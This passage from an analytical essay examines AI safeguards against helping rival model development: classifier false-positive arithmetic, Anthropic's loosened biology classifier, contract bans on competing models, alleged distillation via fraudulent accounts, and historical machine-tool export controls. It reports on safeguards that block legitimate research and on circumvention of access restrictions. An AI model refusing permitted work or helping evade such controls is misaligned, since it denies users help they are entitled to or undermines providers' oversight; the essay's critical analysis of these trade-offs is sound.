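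Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse, but its answers were worse or incomplete, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. All four models are now old, and the experiment covered one phrase and one task. The prompts also contained harmful questions, so the phrase may have drawn attention to them. By contrast, a user quoted by Mowshowitz claimed that writing "for safety reasons" every few words made Fable more helpful. A model can't check whether either phrase is true, and whether such words make it more or less likely to help seems to depend largely on its training.

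### Why most flags may be wrong

A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because the requests it is meant to catch are rare. For example, if 300 of a million requests are real targets, a classifier that catches 90 percent of them flags 270. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,700 requests. Only about 21 percent of its roughly 1,270 flags are then correct.

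If *p* is the share of requests that are real targets, *c* the share of targets caught and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With such a small *p*, this share depends heavily on *f*.

| False-positive rate | Targets flagged | Other requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | About 10,000 | 2.6% |
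| 0.1% | 270 | About 1,000 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 270 | About 100 | 73% |

These inputs are illustrative. The 90 percent is an assumption, and the 300 comes from Anthropic's estimate for its original, hidden safeguard. That estimate counted mistakes too, so the real number of targets could be far smaller.

Anthropic's estimate puts an upper limit on the hidden version's errors. If that safeguard affected only 300 requests in a million, it could have been wrong at most 300 times, a false-positive rate of no more than 0.03 percent. But if only 30 of the 300 were real targets, nine in ten flags would have been wrong, even though the false-positive rate would have been only 0.027 percent. Anthropic's promise of "very few false positives" could therefore have been true even if most of the people affected were doing nothing the company wanted to stop.

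The errors also won't fall evenly. Someone who trains models is much more likely to trigger a classifier for AI development than someone who asks Claude for a recipe. If 20,000 of the million requests concern machine learning, and all 1,000 mistaken flags fall among them, the false-positive rate for that work is 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. A researcher who sends 100 such requests a day would expect about five wrong blocks. Each block may also move the rest of the conversation to the weaker model. A company looking at its total traffic could reasonably think the problem negligible even if a few thousand people ran into it every day.

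The classifier may still do more good than harm. A wrongly flagged student suffers only a modest loss, because Opus answers instead. But a rival laboratory also gets an answer from Opus, so a correct flag achieves less than a full block would. The rule's value depends on how much better Fable is than Opus at the work in question, and a larger gap increases both the harm from wrong flags and the benefit from correct ones.

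### How far precision can improve

Anthropic's biology classifier shows that a very imprecise safeguard can improve quickly. The company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model sooner for everybody else. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose sessions stopped partway through harmless tasks.

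The classifier learns from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and allow. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, the company rewrote these rules over several weeks, describing harmless uses in detail and asking experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks, in which Fable hands a question to Opus, fell by about 85 percent.

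The 85 percent figure covers all fallbacks, including any that were correct. Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement weakened protection. Most of the improvement seems to have come from easy cases, such as questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Fable still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

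Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the request was outside the scope of the rule. A vaccine researcher's legitimate question about growing a virus is within that scope, so blocking it counts as a success. The false-positive rate could therefore fall to zero while such questions were still blocked.

An improvement of the same size would help some AI classifiers more than others. Cutting mistaken flags by 85 percent would lower a false-positive rate of 1 percent to 0.15 percent. In the example above, that would leave about 1,500 mistaken flags and 270 correct ones, so 15 percent of flags would be right. Starting from 0.1 percent, the same cut would leave about 150 mistaken flags, and 64 percent of flags would be right. This assumes that the classifier still catches as many targets as before, which the biology figures don't show.

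Using two classifiers in sequence can also reduce mistakes. Anthropic has described a system in which a fast classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first classifier can flag more harmless exchanges because its flags lead only to a closer check. Suppose it catches 95 percent of targets and flags 2 percent of everything else, and the second classifier then confirms 95 percent of the targets it receives and 5 percent of the rest. Together they catch about 90 percent of targets with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, which neither could achieve alone.

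That multiplication works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. For the script that freezes on 64 chips, both would process the same text, and the accurate one could run for much longer without determining whether a student or a developer of unsafeguarded models had sent it. Better classifiers can remove mistakes caused by misreading the text, but they would still make mistakes when the information they need is missing.

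Safeguards can also become less precise, sometimes by choice. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless but not clearly so. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When Anthropic later gave Fable 5 a new cybersecurity classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This classifier could flag an AI researcher's request for help with a crashed training job, even if the work had nothing to do with frontier models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Measuring only the frontier LLM classifier would therefore understate how often Fable's safeguards interrupt AI research.

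### Why machine learning may be harder than biology

The biology classifier had a lot of room to improve because it began by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic describes the frontier LLM classifier as narrow from the start, so there may not be as many obviously innocent questions to unblock. It can probably still be made more precise, since Anthropic admits that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable sooner. But I would be surprised if another 85 percent reduction came as easily.

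Harmless questions in biology tend to be worded differently from dangerous ones, and a classifier can learn to tell a patient asking about a blood test from somebody growing a virus. In AI research, the blog post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between frontier LLM development and other work, including much safety work, is extremely blurry if it exists at all. That seems too strong for whole projects, because few students pretrain models on tens of thousands of chips. It seems about right for single requests, because a student project and a frontier training run can have the same bug in the code that saves the model.

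The meaning of "frontier" also changes. A training run that was at the frontier two years ago may now be a university project, so Anthropic would have to keep revising its classifier's training examples. If it didn't, the classifier would block more and more ordinary work. Old examples remain useful to a biology classifier, because a virus that was dangerous last year is still dangerous.

Even in biology, Anthropic doesn't expect the classifier to settle the hardest cases. It plans to handle those through trusted access, which relies on checking credentials. AI researchers have no such route, so the classifier has to decide even their hardest cases.

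Safeguards can often draw on more context in machine learning than in biology, because a coding assistant may see a project's configuration files, which state how many chips a job uses and how large the model is. A biologist with bad intentions can describe a weapon as a vaccine project, but it is harder to pass off a job on 10,000 chips as homework and still get useful help with it. A classifier that reads the whole project might therefore separate large efforts from small ones quite well. However, those files still wouldn't show whether a large developer has good safeguards, and reading more of them gives the classifier more chances to wrongly flag a harmless one.

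Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the classifier's false-positive rate. Its September statement that it had measured few false positives suggests that it has a figure, but it doesn't appear to have released one. It also doesn't appear to have said how many real targets the classifier misses or how many user complaints are justified. Without these numbers, nobody outside the company can tell which row of the table is most accurate.

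Outsiders could estimate how often the classifier blocks legitimate research. They might collect 3,000 real requests from university groups, hospitals and safety teams, send each to Fable through the API, and count the refusals labelled "frontier_llm". If there were none, they could say with about 95 percent confidence that the rate for such requests was below 0.1 percent, because the upper limit after *n* trials without a single event is roughly 3/*n*. At 5,000 tokens per request, the input would cost about $150 at Fable 5's launch price, and the answers would cost extra. Estimating how many requests the classifier should block but misses would be much harder, since the testers would need realistic requests from frontier developers, who have little reason to share them.

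## Contract bans on building competing models

AI companies used contracts to restrict help with model-building years before Anthropic built a classifier for that purpose. Some early bans were very broad. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) prohibited using the services it covered "to develop machine learning models or related technology". Read literally, this stopped a student from getting help with a machine-learning exercise. Most current bans apply only to models that compete with the company's own.

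Customers can apply a contract's rules to themselves because they know their own purposes, which a classifier has to infer. This works only if customers are honest and can tell what the rules cover.

### What the clauses leave open

Businesses that buy access to Claude agree, under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, not to "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training "competing AI models", and not to support anyone else who tries. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), its contract with individuals, bans using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", as do its terms for teachers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bars developers who build on Gemini, Google's family of models, from using the service to "develop models that compete with the Services".

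OpenAI has been more specific with businesses. In the 2025 version of its services agreement, it let them use output to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they didn't distribute or sell those models. They could also use output to fine-tune OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service. OpenAI (2023) had offered much the same exceptions in August 2023. A newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, so the exceptions may no longer apply.

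None of the three companies defines "competing" in these documents. People use general-purpose assistants to translate, write code and summarise reports, so a model that does only one of these well could take business from the companies. OpenAI's exception for classifiers suggests that it reads the word broadly, though the exception may only reflect lawyers' caution. Under a narrow reading, a firm that sorts its own email with a small private model would hardly be competing with ChatGPT and would not need an exception.

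"Develop" is just as vague. It clearly covers training a model on an assistant's answers. But suppose a developer asks about the script that freezes while saving a model spread over 64 chips, then copies the corrected line into the training code. The developer is then using output to develop a model. Anthropic and Google restrict any use of the service for this purpose, so their bans could apply even if the developer only reads the explanation and writes the fix by hand.

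It is also unclear whether the bans apply to someone who uses output that another customer generated. Suppose a customer publishes 100,000 answers from ChatGPT and a start-up trains a chatbot on them. If the start-up never accepted OpenAI's terms, it has no contract to break. If it has an account, it could still argue that the published answers aren't its output, because OpenAI defines output as what users receive in response to their own input, and the 2025 agreement excludes answers generated for other people.

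Google's general terms seem broader. ConductAtlas quotes a passage that bans using AI-generated content from Google's services to develop machine-learning models, with no requirement that the models compete and no mention of who requested the content. Anyone who has accepted those terms might break them by training on answers that someone else published. The student with the exercise might break them too.

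### Three customers

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to label 50,000 customer emails as complaints, orders or questions, then trains a small classifier on the labels for its own staff. OpenAI's 2025 agreement expressly allowed this. Anthropic's terms and Google's developer terms have no such exception, but the classifier probably doesn't compete with Claude or Gemini. An AI provider could argue that it competes by replacing requests the company would otherwise pay for, but that would be a strained reading. If the company later sells the classifier, it loses OpenAI's exception and has to work out whether the classifier counts as competing.

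A university that trains an open chat model on the assistant's answers is in a worse position. OpenAI's exception doesn't help, because a chat model doesn't mainly classify data. Whether the university breaches the terms depends on whether a free model from a non-profit institution counts as competing. It might, since businesses that download it may stop paying for Claude. A better model would look more like a breach, and the university can't know at the start how good its model will be. It could ask Anthropic for permission. Anthropic's clause mentions express approval, but it is unclear whether this applies to competing models or only to resale.

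A rival laboratory that uses the assistant for routine code clearly competes, so whether a ban applies depends on what the code is for. None of the three bans covers a script for the payroll office, but Anthropic's and Google's cover a script that loads data for the laboratory's next model, and OpenAI's probably does too, because the code is output. One engineer might write both scripts in an afternoon from the same account.

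The bans therefore cover far more than distillation. Any organisation with a competing model could breach its contract by getting ordinary programming help, however careful it is about safety.

### The accusations against three Chinese laboratories

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 per account.

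| Laboratory | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | What it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1 percent. But the number of exchanges is only a rough guide to their value. If we assume 1,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected 150 million tokens. That is far less than the trillions used in pretraining, but plenty for fine-tuning a model on a particular skill. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and a developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

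Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with "high confidence". It compared network addresses and technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It checked the timing of MiniMax's requests against the company's published product plans. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

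These several kinds of evidence would be hard to dismiss if Anthropic described them accurately. However, Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. Network records can connect an account with a laboratory, but the laboratory's use of the answers is mostly inferred from the questions.

The accusation started an argument about distillation itself as well as the facts. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, placed it in a long-running debate about "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which leading laboratories use to make smaller versions of their own models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the matter as an alleged breach of Anthropic's terms of service.

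Two parts of the alleged breach, evading regional restrictions and using false accounts, don't depend on the meaning of "competing". Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it says the laboratories got around this through resellers with large networks of false accounts. Using a false identity to enter a service that has excluded you is wrong whether or not you train a model on its answers. If a laboratory had bought access openly and trained on the answers, Anthropic would have had a much weaker claim to have been defrauded, although its loss might have been the same.

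### Why distillation is easier to detect than coding help

Large-scale distillation leaves evidence in the overall pattern of use, even when no single request looks suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt is probably harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much harder to explain as legitimate use.

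The rival laboratory that wants help with its data-loading script leaves no such pattern, because its engineers send varied requests at a normal pace, as other programmers do. A company may therefore be able to enforce its ban against bulk collection of answers, but it will struggle to enforce it against ordinary help. Anthropic later attempted this harder task with a classifier for frontier LLM development.

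Better detection also burdens legitimate users. Anthropic said it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because these were the routes people most often abused to set up false accounts. Students and researchers will therefore have to provide more proof of who they are. This seems reasonable if the checks are quick, and a genuine student can pass an identity check by providing that proof, which isn't possible with a classifier's decision.

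### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

Anthropic argued that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and that dangerous abilities could therefore spread without them. This is plausible because a model trained on answers to coding questions learns to code, but those answers contain few refusals, so it has little opportunity to learn when to refuse.

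But distillation doesn't determine how safe the finished model is, because its developer can add safety training afterwards, as Anthropic does with its own models. Anthropic believes DeepSeek used Claude to produce acceptable replacements for politically sensitive questions, probably so that DeepSeek's models would steer users away from forbidden subjects. If so, DeepSeek was adding its own restrictions. Anthropic offered no tests of the finished models that would show whether DeepSeek also added protection against biological weapons.

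The loss of safeguards also depends little on whether the distillation breaks a contract. A start-up with Anthropic's written permission could train on the same coding answers and end up with a model that lacks the same safeguards.

### Whether courts would enforce the bans

Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford doubt that these bans are legally enforceable. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, they point out that AI companies had closed some accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction, and they think the companies had good reason not to sue.

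The owner of a copyrighted book can sue anyone who copies it without permission, including people who never signed a contract. Henderson and Lemley argue that a model's output is largely not copyrightable, so the AI company has nothing to license. Anthropic and OpenAI weaken their position further by assigning whatever rights they have in the output to the customer, because they are then trying to control how customers use something the customers own.

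The companies can still sue for breach of contract, but US federal copyright law may block their claims. It overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to a private version of copyright. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a firm that collects public web pages. X's users owned their posts, and the judge held that X couldn't use state law to control copying of them. Other courts have been more willing to enforce contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence against a man who had copied telephone listings, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect them. An AI company's chances may therefore depend on which court hears the case.

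Henderson and Lemley expect little help from other laws, such as those against hacking and breaking digital locks, and think that bans on competition are even weaker than bans on harmful use. They mostly welcome this, because such terms can discourage honest research and protect companies from competitors. They would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful. Their case seems strongest for someone like the university, which used its own account and did nothing deceptive. Legal claims over false accounts don't depend on who owns the output, so they might survive if the ban on competing models failed.

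A developer that wins its case might not recover much either. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a rival paid $1 million for access in that period and built a model that took $20 million of Anthropic's sales, Anthropic could recover at most $1 million, unless a court set the limit aside. OpenAI protected itself better in its 2025 agreement by keeping the right to claim lost profits when a customer broke the restrictions on use and by removing the cap on damages for wilful misconduct.

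Both companies send most disputes to private arbitration, which produces few public rulings, so the meaning of "competing" may stay unsettled for a long time. The companies can still ask a court to order someone to stop. But a laboratory that got access through a reseller may never have accepted the terms, and an American company would struggle to enforce such an order in China.

### What contracts can do

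The most useful power in these contracts is probably that of closing accounts. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" the customer is breaking the restrictions, without first proving it in court, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. It may also ask customers to verify who they are and how they use the service.

These powers work best against customers who would be hurt by losing their accounts. A university that loses its account halfway through a project has to stop or start again with another company. When Anthropic banned accounts in the distillation networks, new ones replaced them, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Closing accounts makes distillation more expensive, but it won't stop a determined laboratory with money and a willing reseller.

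The bans suit a company that wants to deny help to rivals, but they don't depend on what safeguards the new model has. A hobbyist who uses Claude to remove the refusals from a free model, and never offers the result to anyone, probably doesn't break Anthropic's ban, though Anthropic's separate usage policy might apply.

A company that cared mainly about safeguards could instead let customers train on its output if they tested the new model for dangerous abilities, kept certain refusals and shared the results before release. Anthropic already has a contractual right to ask customers about their use of Claude, so it could ask about these things too. It would have to judge the answers, and a laboratory with false accounts would lie. But the university could show that its model was safe, which would make no difference under the present clause.

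## Export controls on machine tools

Governments restricted second-order capabilities long before AI companies did. Many require companies to get a licence before exporting certain goods, and since the Cold War these have included machine tools, which cut and grind metal into parts. The problem is similar to that of restricting AI help in building models, because a machine that makes propellers for submarines can also make them for ferries. But machine tools are heavy objects with measurable properties that officials can inspect, so if restrictions on second-order capabilities can work at all, they should work for machine tools.

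In a numerically controlled machine tool, a computer moves the cutter and the metal according to a program. Each independent movement, whether along a line or around a pivot, is an axis. A basic milling machine has three axes, for moving left and right, forwards and backwards, and up and down. A five-axis machine can also tilt and turn the cutter or the part. If its controller can coordinate all five movements at once, which engineers call contouring control, the cutter can follow a twisted surface such as a propeller blade without stopping. On a simpler machine, an operator has to stop the machine and reposition the part, which takes time and can introduce errors.

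Military products made with five-axis machine tools include quiet submarine propellers, gyroscope parts and even nuclear weapons, according to *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools* (Watts, Bolton and Miller, 2009), a report for the US Commerce Department. Most civilian buyers make parts for aircraft, engines and cars. Other civilian buyers told the licensing office that they wanted to make moulds for shoe soles or equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle. Precise machine tools can also make parts for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it so fast that a slight imbalance can destroy the centrifuge.

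### Who writes the lists

Western countries began coordinating their controls in 1950 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which tried to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and other communist states. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement with no treaty behind it. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to a communist country. But each government enforced the rules itself, and CoCom couldn't punish one that failed to. It had about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000.

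CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its roughly 40 member countries agree on a list of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, and the others cannot veto it. Many members are now trying to keep machine tools away from Russia, but Russia is also a member and can block additions to the list because changes require consensus.

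The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, keeps separate lists for items made specially for nuclear work and for dual-use goods. At first it concentrated on the nuclear items. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built much of a secret nuclear programme with ordinary industrial equipment. In 1992 the group adopted guidelines for dual-use goods, including machine tools. Its members agreed to refuse a sale if there was an unacceptable risk that the buyer would divert the item to nuclear weapons.

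These guidelines combine list-based and end-use controls. A list-based control applies to any item that meets set technical parameters, whoever buys it, while an end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. For machine tools, the list usually determines whether a company needs a licence, and officials then consider the buyer and the use when deciding whether to grant it. The list therefore keeps the number of cases small enough for officials to examine each one.

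### From accuracy to repeatability

The simplest parameter is the number of axes a machine can move at once. In 2009 the United States required a licence to export any five-axis mill to many countries, regardless of its precision. For mills with three or four axes, it also considered positioning accuracy, which is how close the machine gets to its programmed position.

Accuracy is hard to define. Manufacturers measured it by several national and international standards, and many didn't say which one they had used. Watts and colleagues found one model with an accuracy of 8 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) by an international standard and 4 by a Japanese one. Another had an accuracy of 3 micrometres by the Japanese standard and 10 by a German one. An exporter could make the same machine look much more or less accurate by choosing a different standard.

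A customer can also improve a machine's accuracy after buying it. Suppose a machine tries five times to reach the same point from the same direction and overshoots by 5.0, 5.2, 4.9, 5.1 and 4.8 micrometres. A technician can measure the average error of 5 micrometres with a laser and remove it by programming the controller to stop 5 micrometres earlier. The small differences between the attempts would remain, because they come from things like friction and play in the mechanism, and software can't predict them.

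Repeatability measures only these differences. The usual formula is four times the standard deviation of the stopping positions. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.16 micrometres, so the repeatability is about 0.63 micrometres, both before and after the correction. The formal test repeats this at several points along the axis and takes the worst result. Repeatability is a better guide to the quality of the machine itself, and a buyer can't easily improve it with software.

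Wassenaar members agreed in December 2014 to switch to repeatability. The United States adopted that year's changes the following May, in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015), which revised the machine-tool entry and about 40 others. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs US controls on dual-use goods, revised the entry again after later Wassenaar meetings. A technical limit needs this kind of updating because machines that were once exceptional become ordinary.

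The Wassenaar precision limits for five-axis mills now depend on how far the machine can move along a straight axis. A lower figure means a more precise machine.

| Travel along the axis | The mill is on the list if its repeatability is |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 metre | 0.9 micrometres or lower |
| 1 metre to just under 4 metres | 1.4 micrometres or lower |
| 4 metres or more | 6.0 micrometres or lower |

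The Wassenaar list covers a five-axis mill that can move 80 centimetres along every straight axis if its repeatability is 0.8 micrometres, but not if it is 1.0. The difference is less than one three-hundredth of the width of a human hair, and mills with either repeatability would be interchangeable for most jobs.

The less precise machine may still need a licence, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists nearly all mills that can coordinate five axes, whatever their repeatability. The United States therefore has a second entry, listed in *Classification Details*, for machine tools that the main entry does not cover but that matter for nuclear proliferation.

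These rules are arbitrary near the threshold but predictable. A manufacturer can measure a machine before looking for a customer, and two officials with the same measurements should reach the same answer. None of the AI restrictions described so far is as predictable. But a machine's repeatability doesn't show whether the buyer makes missiles or medical implants, so officials still have to investigate the buyer.

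### Nine axes declared as two

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation began looking for machines that could make better propellers. A small Japanese trading company put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them.

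CoCom prohibited the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet Union. Toshiba Machine therefore told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines it was exporting were a two-axis model for an electric power utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told its own government that its controllers were for simpler machines. Wrubel notes that the model named in the Japanese application didn't appear in Toshiba's sales brochures. No inspector questioned it or noticed that the company had shipped a different machine. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviet Union four machines with five axes, which it described as drilling machines.

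CoCom's rule was clear in this case because a nine-axis machine exceeded the two-axis limit, and officials did not have to predict what the Soviet Union would make with it. But they relied on a form that the exporter had filled in. An AI company that asks users about their purposes also relies on what they report, and it has no physical product to inspect to check their answers.

The Japanese government also relied on the exporter after the sale. According to the chronology in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, the United States first complained to Japan in 1986, and Japan denied the allegation. When US officials returned with better evidence in December, Japan rejected it on the basis of information from Toshiba. Japan admitted the violations only in the middle of 1987. By then, the three-year time limit for prosecuting anyone for selling the machines had passed. A Tokyo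 court instead convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives over parts and software they had supplied later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

Norwegian police eventually found that Kongsberg had illegally exported more than 100 controllers to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987. Most could coordinate three axes, one more than the rules allowed, and probably added little to what Soviet factories could already do. CoCom's limit therefore covered a lot of minor trade along with the few sales that mattered. Engineers who thought the rules pointless may have found them easier to break.

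### The dispute over submarine noise

Propeller noise can reveal a submarine's position, and US officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines much harder to find. *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, in The Christian Science Monitor, cites an anonymous Pentagon source who said the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development. By this estimate, the United States would need to spend $25-30 billion to recover its advantage.

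The timing makes it hard to believe that the nine-axis machines quieted the submarines that caused the alarm. Japanese critics said that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980. The machines were not ready for use until the autumn of 1984, according to an interpreter who accompanied the technicians, and the newest classes of submarine had been launched by the middle of that year. Norman Polmar, an American naval analyst, thought it "highly unlikely" that the machines had affected those classes. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had also mounted the submarines' engines on sound-absorbing supports and made their reactor pumps quieter.

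US officials later thought that the nine-axis machines had made propellers for aircraft carriers and the five-axis machines had made those for submarines. But the five-axis machines also came into operation in 1984, so this doesn't solve the problem with the timing. Toshiba argued that its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. A US government source replied, in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, that the submarines became silent only after the Japanese equipment arrived. If the critics' dates are right, the source had the order of events wrong.

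People also had reasons to choose a high or a low estimate. Toshiba was trying to keep its American market, while the CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the intelligence to argue for more spending on submarines. Even with eight known machines, a known buyer and years of investigation, King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion for the alleged damage. Anyone estimating the harm from an AI's help with a rival's training code will have much less information.

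Polmar thought the machines would cause trouble in the long run by letting the Soviet Union make good propellers faster and more cheaply. This seems the most plausible explanation of the harm. A machine tool can give a country an ability sooner and at lower cost, but rarely one it could never have gained otherwise.

### "General engineering" in Iraq

In a different failure, the British machine-tool manufacturer Matrix Churchill obtained export licences by stating that machines Iraq would use to make munitions were for civilian use. An Iraqi-controlled company had bought the firm in 1987, during Iraq's war with Iran. According to HM Customs & Excise's *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996), the firm then took on two contracts with military uses, one for machine tools to make artillery shell fuses and the other for machine tools to make parts of rocket launchers.

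Applications usually described such a use as "general engineering". That description is much harder to disprove than Toshiba Machine's false claim about two axes, which anyone who looked at the machines could have disproved. It accurately describes what a lathe can do, and a factory that makes shell fuses can also make valves for water pumps. An inspector who visited before production began might have found nothing inconsistent with the application.

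Customs prosecuted three of the firm's directors. The prosecution had to prove that the goods were "specially designed" for military purposes, which is difficult with a general-purpose lathe. It argued that the machines, tooling and computer programs formed a single military package. Its alternative argument relied only on the programs and specified tooling, which had been made for particular weapon parts. A program for cutting a shell fuse is stronger evidence of purpose than a lathe, much as fine-tuning data is stronger evidence than a training script.

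The court never ruled on either argument, because the case collapsed over whether the government had wanted to know the machines' true use. Alan Clark, a former trade minister, had met machine-tool manufacturers in January 1988. He had told investigators that he was discussing machines for general engineering, not military use. Under cross-examination in November 1992, he in effect accepted that the manufacturers might have inferred that they didn't need to state the true use. The prosecution dropped the case, and the judge directed the jury to acquit.

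The government appointed a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate, and he published his report in February 1996. He found that ministers had not licensed ammunition, guns, tanks or bombs for Iraq, a finding the government emphasised in Parliament (Hansard, 1996). But between 1988 and 1990, junior ministers had agreed to interpret the export guidelines more liberally. According to MEED's *How the UK backed Saddam*, this allowed exports of previously prohibited machine tools, and the ministers told neither Parliament nor Customs. Britain therefore refused to sell Iraq shells while licensing machines that could make them. A strict rule on first-order goods achieves much less if officials are lax about second-order ones.

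Some of the evidence about the machines' real purpose had reached the government. Paul Henderson, one of the defendants, was also an intelligence source. He gave his contact blueprints in 1989 and information about the rocket project in 1990, but nobody connected the two. Customs investigators had also seen an intelligence report on the exports in October 1989 without recognising its significance. This account comes from Customs, which was defending its own conduct and insisted that Henderson had never disclosed that the two contracts were military. Still, an end-use control depends on someone connecting such evidence before the machines leave, and on ministers wanting to know what the machines are for.

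### Third countries and other suppliers

A buyer who can't get a machine tool into their own country may be able to install it in another. In the early 2000s, the network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan was helping Libya build uranium centrifuges. It arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering, a company in Malaysia, to make thousands of the parts. Western authorities intercepted a shipment on its way to Libya in October 2003. Malaysian police reported in 2004 that the company had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

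Libya would have aroused suspicion if it had tried to buy precise machine tools, but an engineering company in Malaysia did not. The network could therefore keep the machines in Malaysia and ship only the finished parts. Malaysia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no comprehensive law on such exports until 2010. Investigators uncovered the scheme through intelligence on the network's members and shipments, and would have learned little from the machines' technical parameters.

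Buyers can also get equivalent items from suppliers outside the controls. This is called foreign availability, and it has weakened controls on machinery for decades. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, asked to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Wrubel recounts that the US government first refused, then relented because a French company had already supplied similar machines. CoCom still blocked the sale because France had never admitted to supplying them. Cyril Bath lost the business, though the Soviet Union still got its presses.

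US officials consider an item to have foreign availability if the country in question can actually get it from a source outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. Watts and colleagues applied these criteria to five-axis machines in 2009. They found 45 companies making 183 models in China, Taiwan, Brazil, India and Russia, all places for which American exporters needed a licence. All but three of the companies were in China or Taiwan. Watts and colleagues concluded that this supply was enough to make the US control ineffective for certain mills, but they didn't have enough data to say the same about grinding machines.

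American Machinist's *We told you so*, an industry column, took the report as confirmation that China could get whatever five-axis machines it wanted, but the evidence on quality was weaker. The report compares only eight Chinese models with less than two metres of travel, because most manufacturers didn't publish usable figures. By the international standard, their accuracy ranged from 8 to 12 micrometres, while American machines ranged from 3 to 35. The Chinese machines could clearly replace many American ones, but the figures don't show that China could match the best.

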